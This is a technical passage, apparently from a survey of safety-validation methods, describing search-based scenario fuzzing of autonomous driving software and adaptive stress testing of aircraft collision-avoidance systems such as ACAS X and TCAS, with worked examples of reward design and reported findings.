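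Like the formulas that Corso and Kochenderfer proposed for failing signals, a region is more useful to an engineer than a single crash because it shows which settings matter. The region above is defined by three of the nine settings. Fog isn't one of them, which fits the group's rule that a test is critical only if the system recognised the pedestrian. After a repair, engineers can also draw new tests from the whole region, whereas replaying one crash would only show that the repair prevents that crash.

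In his 2018 talk *Automated Testing of Autonomous Driving Assistance Systems*, Briand drew one region as a 4-by-26-metre rectangle on a plan of the road. The system was likely to fail if a pedestrian started there at less than 6 km/h while the car was going faster than 36 km/h. He suggested using such regions to debug the system or the simulator, choose better hardware and decide when to warn the driver. Three engineers at IEE, a partner company, found the descriptions understandable and helpful, but that is a small sample.

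Some failures occur only in a very narrow range of settings, which a decision tree could easily miss. In one test by Zhong and colleagues, the car under test turns right behind another car that hides a pedestrian. If the leading car drives at 3 m/s, the car under test sees the pedestrian too late and hits them. If the leading car drives at 4 m/s, the car under test sees the pedestrian earlier and brakes. If the leading car drives at 2 m/s, the car under test sees the pedestrian late but is moving slowly enough to stop.

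### Scripted manoeuvres: AV-FUZZER

A few numbers can describe a pedestrian walking straight across the road, but a driver who overtakes, cuts in and brakes needs a script. In *AV-FUZZER*, Li, Li and colleagues wrote each script as a table with a row for each of the other vehicles and a column for each time step. Each cell contains a manoeuvre: change to a target speed between 0 and 41 m/s, follow the lane, or change lanes. One row might read "speed up to 50 mph, move left, move right". Mutation changes one cell, and crossover swaps whole rows between two tests. The search fills in the whole table before the run, so these scripts are open loop.

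The fitness function starts from a quantity called the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it would travel before stopping under comfortable braking. The program measures δ four times a second, and a test's score is the lowest value. In one crash the search found, Apollo was 7.3 metres behind a stopped car when it began to brake from 41 km/h. It needed at least 8.75 metres to stop, so its safety potential δ was −1.45 metres or lower.

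When the genetic algorithm finds a near miss, it pauses while a local search tries small variations with twice the usual mutation rate. If the scores stop improving, the program generates 1,000 random scripts and restarts from those that differ most from everything it has tried.

Li and colleagues tested Apollo 3.5 for ten hours on a simulated freeway and ten hours on a city street. They found 13 safety violations, while random scripts produced one and a step-wise adversary using reinforcement learning produced five. They sorted the 13 into five types:

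- An overtaking car cuts in and brakes. Apollo does not anticipate the manoeuvre and runs into the back of it.
- Apollo plans a long curve around two slow cars, keeps to the plan when they speed up, and hits one while straddling two lanes.
- A slow car drifts into Apollo's lane. In one case Apollo estimated its speed as zero when it was 4.56 m/s.
- The car in front hits a stationary car and stops dead, and Apollo cannot stop in time.
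- Apollo perceives two cars side by side as one car in the next lane, and hits the other.

Another 180 hours of testing produced 46 more violations, all of the same five types. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the search was saturated. However, the search had exhausted only the scenarios its scripts allowed, which were a few manoeuvres by other vehicles on two stretches of road. The results are little evidence of how Apollo handles junctions.

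### AutoFuzz and the counting of distinct failures

Zhong and colleagues built AutoFuzz to find as many different violations as possible. The user chooses a situation, such as a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, and the simulator's programming interface determines which settings exist and which combinations are valid. The situations had between 11 and 47 settings. A genetic algorithm proposes tests, and a small neural network, trained on earlier runs, ranks them by how likely they are to produce a new violation. If the network's prediction for a test has low confidence, AutoFuzz uses the network's gradient to find small changes that would make a violation more likely.

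In four situations in CARLA, AutoFuzz found 10 to 39% more unique violations than the best competing method, a difference of 41 to 135 violations. The violations were collisions in two situations and driving off the road or into the wrong lane in the other two. The competing methods included versions of AV-FUZZER and the decision-tree search. In a test of Apollo 6.0, AutoFuzz found 76 unique collisions in 240 simulations, compared with 16 for AV-FUZZER.

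All these totals depend on how "unique" is defined. If a car hits a stationary pedestrian, a tester could change the colour of a distant vehicle and record a second crash. Briand's group counted two tests as distinct if they differed in one weather or road setting, or clearly in one speed, position or direction, so slightly heavier rain would be enough to make a test distinct.

Zhong and colleagues were stricter. By default, they counted two violations as different only if at least 10% of the settings differed, and a numerical setting differed only if the gap was at least half its permitted range. With 26 settings, that meant at least three had to differ. In one experiment, AutoFuzz found 169 unique violations under this rule in 300 simulations. It found 35 when the team required 20% of the settings to differ. When the team instead raised the required gap from 50% to 75% of the range, it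 found none, because it could no longer generate a valid test that was different enough from the earlier ones.

AutoFuzz also had an advantage because it discards near-duplicates during the search, using the same rule that decides the final count. Some competitors wasted most of their runs on repeats, and in one situation only 10% of one method's violations were unique. When Zhong and colleagues added duplicate removal to one competitor, AutoFuzz still found more.

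Even their stricter rule compares the settings rather than the crashes, so two violations with the same cause count twice if three irrelevant settings differ. In *SCENORITA*, Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) instead compared the violations themselves. For a collision, they recorded where it occurred, how fast the car was going, which side was hit, and the type, size and speed of the other road user. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar violations, which reduced 5,617 violations by Apollo 7.0 to 1,146. Only 62 of these were collisions, and most of the others were slow lane changes, hard braking and speeding.

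Li and colleagues grouped crashes by apparent cause, which reduced 59 violations to five types. This count is the most useful one for someone repairing the software, but a person has to study every crash and judge its cause.

Huai and colleagues also reran the two older tools on Apollo 7.0 and counted 7 unique violations for AV-FUZZER and 37 for AutoFuzz. Their own tool, SCENORITA, found 305 on the same map as AutoFuzz. However, AutoFuzz could not run for more than an hour at a time, so its five runs totalled about five hours, compared with 60 hours for SCENORITA. AutoFuzz therefore found about seven unique violations an hour and SCENORITA about five, although this comparison favours the shorter runs because new violations become harder to find as a run goes on.

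They could not reproduce AutoFuzz's results on Apollo and traced the problem to the simulator. In one configuration, detected objects flickered in and out of view, and in another, Apollo received no information about pedestrians. This casts doubt on the 76 collisions with Apollo 6.0, but not on the 10 to 39% result, which came from a different simulator.

### Traffic made of copies: DoppelTest

A crash can be unique and still not be the fault of the system under test. SCENORITA reran AV-FUZZER and reports 190 collisions from one 12-hour run, none of which it attributes to Apollo. In 69 of them another car hit Apollo from behind, and in the other 121 a car changed lanes recklessly. Under SCENORITA's automatic rule, Apollo counts as not at fault whenever the other car is still crossing a lane boundary at impact. The rule could therefore also exclude some crashes that Li and colleagues considered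 avoidable, such as the one with the slowly drifting car.

Huai, Chen and colleagues, in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, avoided much of this argument by having a separate copy of Apollo 7.0 drive each vehicle. If two vehicles collide, at least one copy must have made a mistake. Before each run, their tool, DoppelTest, sets the number of vehicles, their routes and starting times, the pedestrians' routes and the timing of the traffic lights. The vehicles then react to one another during the run. DoppelTest gives each copy the exact positions of the others, so it tests Apollo's prediction and planning but not its perception.

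The genetic algorithm favours tests in which road users come close together, routes cross, the copies make many different decisions, and violations occur. In 240 hours it produced 165 violations. The team dismissed 42 because a scripted pedestrian had walked into a slow car that had the right of way. The other 123 came from eight kinds of bug. The most common were slow reactions when another road user changed direction (41 cases) and rolling through stop signs (33).

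For comparison, the team spent another 240 hours testing one copy of Apollo among random vehicles that drove at constant speed and did not react to other traffic. This produced 1,109 collisions, all solely the fault of the other vehicle, which rear-ended Apollo in 1,097 of them.

One of DoppelTest's crashes involved three copies of Apollo. The first had stopped, and the second crossed the centre line to pass it, then paused on the line for the third, which was coming the other way. The third tried to go around the second and also stopped. The second then returned to its lane and hit the first, which had started moving again. A constant-speed script would be unlikely to produce this sequence, because each copy was responding to what the others had just done. But all the traffic drives like Apollo, so if Apollo never cuts in sharply, DoppelTest cannot show how Apollo responds to a human driver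 who does.

### Scenario languages: Scenic and VerifAI

The tools above each have their own format for a test. Scenic, a programming language that Daniel Fremont and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets a tester describe a whole family of tests in a few lines:

```
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'HardRainNoon')
ego = new Car
lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(10, 30), with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(Range(5, 10))
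stopped = new Car ahead of lead by Range(20, 60)
require (distance from ego to stopped) < 80
```

The car under test is called "ego". Another car drives 10 to 30 metres ahead of it at 5 to 10 m/s, towards a stationary car, in sunshine or heavy rain. Scenic draws a random value from each range, and draws again if the result breaks the requirement in the last line. This can take a long time if very few draws satisfy the requirements.

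VerifAI, a toolkit from the same research group, can replace the random draws with a search for low robustness values. The tester writes `VerifaiRange` instead of `Range`, and VerifAI chooses the value using a method such as simulated annealing or Bayesian optimisation. It also stores the failures in a table so engineers can look for settings that the failures share. Scenic scripts can also contain triggers.

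### Language models that write the tests

Several projects from 2026 use a large language model for part of the script-writing. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that generates scripts in an extended version of Scenic. The tests ran in CARLA with Autoware, another open-source driving system, on straight roads, curves and two kinds of junction, and included illegal overtaking and a head-on collision in poor visibility. In most cases, the automatic checker counted as many rule violations as human assessors did. This is evidence that the scripts and the checker work, but it doesn't show that a language model finds more failures than an optimiser would.

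Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, used a language model only to prepare the search. Their tool, SLaFE, gives the text of a traffic law to GPT-4o-mini, which extracts the conditions for breaking it, such as a pedestrian on a crossing and a car entering it. The program turns these into a starting test and an area of road that the car must not enter. The score is the share of the road within the car's reach that lies in this area:

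score = |R_D ∩ R_T| / |R_D|

R_D is the area the car can reach, and R_T is the area where it would break the law. The genetic algorithm raises the score by placing other vehicles where the car could have driven legally, and by moving vehicles out of the way if they block its path to the forbidden area. It also shares promising tests between similar laws, so a test for parking on a crossing may help find a test for parking too close to one.

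With three hours of computing for each method, SLaFE made Apollo 7.0 break all ten laws tested. VioHawk, the best competitor, made it break nine, and the other methods no more than three. SLaFE took 5.1 minutes per law on average, and VioHawk 9.0. These times are not quite comparable, because SLaFE works on several laws at once and each violation was timed only from the previous one. A fairer comparison is with a version of SLaFE that didn't share tests between laws. That version made Apollo break nine laws and needed 11.7 simulations per law, compared with 5.5 for the full version. The improvement came from the evolutionary search, since both versions used the same language model.

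*ROMAN* (2026) covers far more laws. A neural network with an attention mechanism learns how traffic events depend on one another and composes complete tests in CARLA. A language model rates how risky it is to break each law, and the generator concentrates on the laws rated riskiest to break. The tool produced violations of all 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law in its test set. At junctions of two-way roads, the older tool ABLE missed three clauses and LawBreaker, also older, missed eight.

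Many of these results come from old software. SLaFE's 2026 results, for example, come from Apollo 7.0 and a discontinued simulator. *Drivora* (2026) presents a shared platform for running search methods on different driving systems, including newer ones that use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. In one demonstration, one of these newer systems mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and stayed where it was. A search that only rewards collisions could easily miss this failure, because a stationary car may never hit anything. The platform can also put several copies of the same driving system on the road, as DoppelTest does, but the work published on it so far consists of demonstrations and does not systematically compare search methods.

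## How an adversary that acts at every step is built

An adversary that acts at every step needs a rule for choosing the next disturbance and a score from which to learn that rule, unlike a traffic script, which stays the same whatever the car under test does. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing (AST) to find the most likely ways for aircraft to come too close to each other (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2015). Other researchers have since adapted it to cars and ships.

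### Stress testing as a decision process

AST treats the search as a Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state, s, is everything in the simulator at one moment, including the internal memory of the system under test. The action, x, is the disturbance for the next time step, and each transition is one simulator step.

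*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. With one pedestrian, the disturbance at each step consisted of six numbers, so an episode of 100 steps had 600. Two of the six set the pedestrian's acceleration, and the other four set the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

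Here the environment model, p(x | s), gives a probability density that depends on the current state. AST looks for the failure that maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

with one factor for each step.

### The reward

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the reward has to express both the failure and this product as things that can be added up. In their 2018 article, Lee and colleagues use three terms:

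- R_E, a bonus, if the episode ends in a failure
- −d, if the episode ends without one, where d is the miss distance
- log p(x | s), at every earlier step

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the failure with the highest total is also the most probable. The 2015 version gave 0 for a failure and minus infinity for an episode without one. Every failure therefore scored higher than every miss, but a near miss scored the same as a wide one, so the adversary could not learn from near misses.

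Suppose an episode has three steps, and the gust at each step follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density of a gust of size x is −x²/2, leaving out a constant that is the same for every gust. Gusts of 2, 2 and 0 make the aircraft fail, and their log-densities add up to −(4 + 4 + 0)/2 = −4. Gusts of 3, 0 and 0 also make it fail, and their log-densities add up to −9/2 = −4.5. The first failure is therefore about 1.6 times as likely as the second, although it needs two strong gusts instead of one.

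In a third episode there are no gusts, and the aircraft misses a failure by d = 1, so the episode scores −1. If R_E is 0, this is higher than the score for either failure, and the adversary learns not to disturb the aircraft. The bonus R_E must exceed 3 for the first failure to score higher than the miss, and 3.5 for the second. Testers don't know in advance how unlikely a failure will be, so they make the gap between the scores for failures and misses very large. Koren and colleagues gave a failure 0 points and subtracted 10,000 points for an episode without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end.

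Leaving out the constant is harmless only if all episodes have the same number of steps. With a standard deviation of 1, the constant subtracts 0.92 from the log-density of each step, which favours early failures. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the log-density of an undisturbed step is +1.38, so the adversary would gain by delaying the crash.

Some studies replace the log-density with a simpler measure. For a normal distribution, the log-density is −M²/2 plus a constant, where M is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the expected one. Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + M). In the gust example, this gives −2.2 for the gusts of 2, 2 and 0, and −1.4 for the single gust of 3, which reverses their order. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) used −M, which gives −4 and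 −3 and also reverses the order. Both substitutes favour one violent disturbance over several moderate ones, so the failure they rank highest may not be the most likely one under the model.

Discounting, a common practice in reinforcement learning, has a similar effect because it makes later rewards count for less. Koren and Kochenderfer multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, which reduces the penalty for an unlikely disturbance at the fiftieth step to 61% of what it would be at the first. Lee and colleagues turned discounting off for this reason.

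### Choosing random seeds instead of disturbances

So far the adversary has read the state and set the disturbance directly. Many simulators allow neither, and the aircraft software that Lee and colleagues tested kept its memory hidden. They got round this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A pseudorandom number generator computes a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. At each step the adversary chooses a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from p(x | s). Lee and colleagues call this a seed-action simulator. It needs only three commands:

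- INITIALIZE returns the simulator to its starting state.
- STEP takes a seed, draws the disturbance and advances the simulation by one step. It returns the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.
- ISTERMINAL reports whether the episode is over.

Suppose the adversary has sent the seeds 4102, 77 and 3958. To try a different third step, it calls INITIALIZE, sends 4102 and 77 again, and then sends a new seed. Repeating the first two seeds returns the simulator to exactly the state it was in after the second step, so the list [4102, 77] can stand for that state. The adversary has no access to what these seeds produced, which might be a light headwind and a left turn.

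This is convenient with large simulators because a programmer only has to set one global seed and doesn't have to collect the internal variables of every component. But every random number must come from that seed, or replaying the seeds may lead to a different state.

Seeds drawn uniformly at random produce disturbances at their natural frequencies, so an untrained adversary does the same as ordinary random testing. But neighbouring seeds are unrelated, so the adversary cannot make a gust slightly stronger by choosing a nearby seed. If seed 77 gives a gust that almost causes a failure, seed 78 may give no wind at all. One seed also determines every disturbance in that step. Koren and colleagues found that with two pedestrians, the search could not choose a good movement for one without also changing the other's.

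### Monte Carlo tree search

Lee and colleagues chose the seeds using Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the starting state, each branch is a seed, and each node is the list of seeds that leads to it. Each iteration runs one complete episode in four stages.

**Selection.** Starting from the root, the algorithm follows branches that are already in the tree. At each node it first decides whether to try a new seed. There are so many seeds that it could otherwise pick a new one every time and never find out what follows from any of them. A rule called progressive widening allows a new seed only if

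|X(s)| < k · N(s)^α

Here |X(s)| is the number of seeds already tried at the node, and N(s) is the number of visits to it. Lee and colleagues set k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

If the rule doesn't allow a new seed, the algorithm picks the existing one with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, x))

Q(s, x) is the average total reward that has followed seed x from this node, and N(s, x) is the number of times the algorithm has tried it. The second term adds a bonus for seeds it has tried less often. Suppose the algorithm has visited a node 100 times. One seed has an average of −300 after 20 tries, and another has an average of −350 after 4. With c = 100, the value Lee and colleagues used, the totals are −252 and −243, so the algorithm picks the second seed. With c = 10 it would pick the first. A suitable c therefore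 depends on the size of the rewards, and would change if the tester measured the miss distance in metres instead of feet.

**Expansion.** When the algorithm reaches a list of seeds that isn't in the tree, it adds a node for it.

**Rollout.** From the new node, it runs the rest of the episode with random seeds.

**Update.** It then goes back along the path and corrects the average at each node in the tree:

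Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + (q − Q(s, x)) / N(s, x)

Here q is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. If a seed averages −300 over four tries and the fifth try yields −200, the new average is −280.

AST is meant to find the single best episode, so an average is a slightly odd guide. A seed that leads to one likely failure and 20 harmless episodes may have a worse average than a seed that always leads to near misses. The best episode may also occur during a rollout, whose later steps the tree does not store. The 2018 version of the algorithm therefore keeps a separate record of the best complete list of seeds, which engineers can replay to reproduce the failure. The 2015 version instead searched for the best first seed, held it fixed, and then searched for the second.

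Tree search can also work with the disturbances themselves. Corso and colleagues describe a method where each branch stands for a range of disturbances, such as gusts between 10 and 20 knots. To judge a new branch, an optimiser of the kind used for fixed settings searches for the worst complete signal whose first steps stay within the ranges chosen so far. The tree sets the ranges, and the optimiser finds the exact values. Adding the tree significantly improved the Nelder–Mead method, which explores little by itself. CMA-ES gained less because it already explores widely.

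### Neural networks as adversaries

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. In the design by Koren and colleagues, the network receives the position and velocity of each pedestrian relative to the car. It outputs the centre of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the next disturbance. The width of the distribution is learned separately. At first the disturbances are nearly arbitrary. After each batch of episodes, the training program compares the total reward that followed each disturbance with the reward it expected from that state:

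A(s, x) = Q(s, x) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected total from state s, and A is called the advantage. The program adjusts the network to make that disturbance more likely in similar states if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative.

A large adjustment based on a few lucky episodes can ruin a policy that was working. Koren and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Sitorus and colleagues use a simpler successor, proximal policy optimisation, which compares the probability of a disturbance under the new and the old policy:

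r = π_new(x | s) / π_old(x | s)

The training objective stops rewarding changes once r leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a successful disturbance by more than 20% in one update brings no further benefit.

Unlike a tree of seeds, the network sets the size of each disturbance, so training can make a gust slightly stronger or bring an unnecessary sensor error close to zero. In the pedestrian tests, it found collisions that were more likely to occur than those the tree search found, and it used fewer simulator steps. But the network needed the simulator's state as input, so the simulator was no longer a complete black box.

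Koren and Kochenderfer removed this requirement in 2019 with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the previous disturbance and the starting conditions of the episode. If the simulator is otherwise deterministic, the starting conditions and all the disturbances so far determine the current state, and the network learns to keep the relevant information in its memory.

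### What a policy adds to a single failure

A tree search returns one list of seeds, which reproduces one failure from one starting state. If the car starts five metres further back, the same list may produce a harmless episode, and the search has to begin again. A policy can respond to the new situation.

Koren and Kochenderfer varied five starting conditions: the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's speed, and two coordinates for the pedestrian's position. Splitting each range in two gives 32 regions, and splitting it in three gives 243, each of which would need its own search. They instead trained one policy on starting conditions drawn at random from the whole range. This policy produced 25 collisions from the centres of the 32 regions, while policies trained separately for each centre produced 30, but its collisions scored better on average. When they started it from many points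 within each region, it found a collision in all 32, but they did not test the separate policies this way.

A policy may also remain useful when the software changes. Sitorus and colleagues trained theirs on many ship encounters. They report that it generalised across them, that further training improved it, and that it could be made effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system. In routine testing, engineers could then keep the adversary from one software release to the next instead of training a new one each time.

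Their work also concerns how often the adversary should act. An earlier ship adversary set the other vessel's acceleration at short, fixed intervals, and could steer continually towards the ship under test in a way no real crew would. The event-based adversary instead sets a waypoint for the vessel to steer towards, and chooses another only when the vessel gets near it. Each new waypoint must also bring the vessel closer to its destination. The first version of this method produced more plausible routes but found only near-collisions, so the team added more adversary ships.

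### What each version needs from the simulator

All these methods need a simulator that can return to a starting state, advance one step at a time and report failures. They also need the probability of each disturbance, or a substitute for it. A tester who can only start a complete run and read the final score has to use a fixed-parameter search. Beyond this, the requirements differ:

| Adversary | What it chooses | Further requirements |
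|---|---|---|
| Tree search over seeds | a random seed | one seed that controls all randomness, so that replays are exact |
| Network that reads the state | the disturbance itself | access to the state, and inputs for setting disturbances |
| Recurrent network | the disturbance itself | inputs for setting disturbances, and no other randomness |

The network that reads the state is best at handling randomness that the tester cannot control, such as small timing differences between programs, because it can base its next disturbance on the state that actually resulted. However, replaying the same disturbances may not reproduce the failure.

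### Comparing two systems

Engineers who replace one controller with another often want to know whether the new one fails where the old one did not. Lee and colleagues developed differential adaptive stress testing to find such failures. Running AST on the new system and replaying each failure on the old one might return only failures that both share, because the search ignores the old system. The differential method runs two simulators in parallel, one with the system under test and the other with a baseline. Both receive the same seed at each step, so they draw the same disturbances until the two systems begin to behave differently. After that, each simulator draws disturbances that suit its own state.

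The reward combines the results of both:

- R_E if the system under test fails, or −d₁ if it doesn't
- −R_E if the baseline fails, or +d₂ if it doesn't
- log p₁ + log p₂ for the disturbances at each step

The two simulators together accept a seed and return a reward, as a single simulator does, so the same tree search works unchanged. Lee and colleagues used it to look for encounters in which the new aircraft system ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not, and then for the reverse.

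The bonus has to be larger here than in ordinary AST because the adversary also earns reward when the baseline stays far from danger. Suppose the bonus, R_E, is 1,000 and distances are in feet. If the system under test fails while the baseline keeps 800 feet of separation, the outcome is worth 1,800 points. If neither fails, but the system under test keeps 600 feet of separation and the baseline keeps 3,000, the outcome is worth 2,400. With a bonus this small, the search would score the encounter without a failure above the one with a failure.

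### Known weaknesses

In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that AST is prone to local convergence, meaning it may settle on a failure that is only the most likely of its kind. The reward encourages this because, after the first failure, the adversary can improve its score only by making failures more probable, and it gets no extra reward for finding a different type. For example, if a car has one fault that affects braking and another that affects lane changes, the search could spend its whole budget refining the braking failure.

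Koren and colleagues also point out that finding the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This holds only if the search has found the true maximum, which a black-box search with a limited budget cannot guarantee. The limit also applies to each failure separately, not to their total. A thousand different failures, each half as likely as the most likely one, would together be 500 times as likely as that one.

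AST also depends heavily on the miss distance. A mature controller fails only after unlikely disturbances, so the log-probability term pushes the adversary away from failures until it has found one. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) removed the miss distance from the pedestrian-crossing test. Deep reinforcement learning then found no failure in 100 rounds of training. Tree search still found failures in episodes of 50 steps, but not when the same duration was divided into 100 steps. Both methods had found failures easily in the version with the miss distance, but the pedestrian also started two metres closer to the road in that version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the miss distance.

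Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for difficult video games, found failures in the longer episodes too. It keeps a collection of points it has reached, returns to a promising one by replaying the disturbances that led there, and explores at random from that point. A second stage trains a network to find a more likely version of the failure, starting from the last step of the failed episode and moving the starting point back towards the beginning. This stage found more likely versions of the failures from all three methods, although it used ten times as much simulation per round as the first stage.

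Even when a miss distance is available, it may be a poor measure of how close an episode came to failure. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance at the closest approach. Like the unscaled robustness value, this can make a vertical pass well outside the limit look more dangerous than a horizontal pass only slightly outside it. Koren and colleagues measured the distance at the end of the episode, so a pedestrian who narrowly escaped the car and walked on would count as a wide miss.

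AST, like any search for the most likely failure, is only as accurate as its disturbance model. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian tends to keep walking in the same direction at the same speed, and acknowledged that real behaviour may depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

The basic formulation also assumes that disturbances at different times are independent, but a strong gust often lasts for several steps. Two successive gusts of size 2 score −4 if they are independent. If their correlation is 0.8, they score about −2.2, because the second gust is more likely after the first. A tester can account for this by including the previous gust in the state, so that p(x | s) depends on it. Otherwise the search will underestimate how likely failures are when they are caused by sustained wind or by a sensor that stays wrong for several seconds.

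## What step-by-step adversaries found in aircraft systems

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing while helping to validate ACAS X, the intended successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS entered operation in 1993, and large transport and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry a system like it.

### What TCAS and ACAS X do

TCAS and ACAS X track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, give the pilot a resolution advisory, which is an instruction about vertical speed. The mildest advisories only forbid climbing or descending. A stronger one orders a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, and the system can later raise this to 2,500 or reverse the direction. Neither TCAS nor the version of ACAS X in these tests issues instructions to turn. When one aircraft receives an advisory, its equipment sends a coordination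 message to the others so that two aircraft don't both climb or both descend.

ACAS X chooses its advisories very differently from TCAS. Its designers described an encounter as a decision problem with uncertain information and had a computer work out the best advisories in advance. TCAS has an excellent safety record, but its unnecessary alerts would increase as air traffic grows. ACAS X avoids many of these by alerting later, which leaves less time to act.

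### The simulated encounter

The two-aircraft tests used a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar recordings of the whole US airspace. The model supplied realistic starting positions that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). It also gave the probability of each pilot's next command when no advisory was active. Lee and colleagues fixed the starting position for each search and let the adversary vary only the pilots' commands, which set vertical speed, turn rate and acceleration once a second for up to 50 seconds. The sensors had no noise, and all aircraft carried ACAS X.

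The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly, but only after a delay of five seconds for the first advisory and three seconds for any later one. During the first delay they kept flying as they had intended, so the adversary still controlled their climbs and descents. After that, the advisory determined the vertical speed, and the adversary could change only the turns and airspeed.

### Two aircraft

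The search simulated 2,000 encounters from each of 100 starting positions and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of those positions. In a separate comparison on a laptop, the team gave tree search and plain random simulation the same computing time. Tree search found more NMACs as the time limit rose, while random simulation found none at any limit.

In one of the 18, plotted by Lee and colleagues, a pilot's delay turns a correct advisory into a dangerous one. The aircraft turn towards each other, and aircraft 1 changes its vertical speed twice. ACAS X tells aircraft 1 to climb while it is still the higher of the two, and tells aircraft 2 to level off and then descend. If the pilots obeyed at once, the aircraft would move apart. But pilot 1 flies on as intended for five seconds, during which the aircraft cross in altitude. When pilot 1 begins to climb, aircraft 1 is below aircraft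 2 and climbs towards it.

ACAS X then reverses both advisories, but the pilots take three seconds to react and keep following the old ones until then. An aircraft climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute covers 75 feet in that time. If the pilot then changes direction at a quarter of g, the acceleration ACAS X is designed for, the aircraft travels another 39 feet before it stops moving the wrong way. Two aircraft doing this towards each other lose about 228 feet of vertical separation, more than twice the 100-foot limit. The NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the episode.

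Few of the 18 NMACs had a single cause. In another encounter, the altitudes crossed in a similar way, but one aircraft was also turning at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast. ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's motion from its distance, bearing and altitude, so a fast turn leaves it less time to react.

In other encounters, the pilot spent the five-second delay manoeuvring hard in the opposite direction to the advisory. ACAS X resolved most of these, and an NMAC usually required very aggressive flying. In a further group, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other, leaving too little time for any advisory to prevent an NMAC. Lee and colleagues add that such manoeuvres are less likely in reality than in the model, because real pilots get an earlier traffic alert, which the simulator left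 out. The designers could make ACAS X intervene before such a manoeuvre, but it would then also issue more alerts in ordinary traffic.

### Three aircraft and a fault in coordination

The team also spaced three aircraft evenly around a circle, flying towards the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. This situation is much harder than two aircraft meeting by chance. The search ran 1,000 simulated encounters from each of 100 starting positions and found NMACs from 25 of those positions. In one case, an aircraft was caught between one below it and another descending from above, and Lee and colleagues doubt that any satisfactory solution existed.

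The most useful finding was a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. The equipment decides which aircraft should pass above the other for one pair at a time. Three aircraft form three pairs, so there are eight possible combinations of decisions. In six of them, one aircraft should pass above both others and one below both. The third receives conflicting messages, so it stays level while the others go around it. In the other two combinations, all three aircraft receive conflicting messages because the decisions form a circle. For example, aircraft 1 should pass above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1.

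In the encounters the search found, all three aircraft received a "multi-threat" advisory with the same vertical rate. The pilots followed it, and the aircraft converged without gaining vertical separation. In one example, the NMAC occurred after 38 seconds. The ACAS X developers already knew that coordinating aircraft in pairs could cause this, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The search rediscovered a real design fault without any information about how the software worked.

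### ACAS X against TCAS

Lee and colleagues used their differential method to compare a later prototype of ACAS X with the current version of TCAS. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten highest-scoring episodes from each, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these, a near mid-air collision occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles, 39 of 27,000 episodes had a near mid-air collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X.

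In one of the 28, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each moving at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advisories for both to level off, but they were moving too fast to do so before they crossed in altitude. It then strengthened the advisories in the same directions, which now brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory, and the aircraft passed safely.

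In other cases TCAS succeeded because it alerted earlier. One aircraft was climbing at more than 80 feet per second while turning. At that speed it would climb 400 feet during the five-second delay and nearly 400 more while levelling off at a quarter of g. ACAS X issued its instruction to level off too late, whereas TCAS had already issued advisories to both aircraft.

TCAS had trouble when aircraft were at nearly the same altitude. In one encounter, two aircraft approached nearly head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed. The pilots' responses brought them closer, TCAS reversed the advisories, and the aircraft crossed a second time before the pilots reacted. The NMAC occurred at the third crossing. ACAS X chose directions slightly earlier and kept to them. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain this, since both systems receive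 the other aircraft's altitude only in steps of 25 feet and must estimate its vertical speed.

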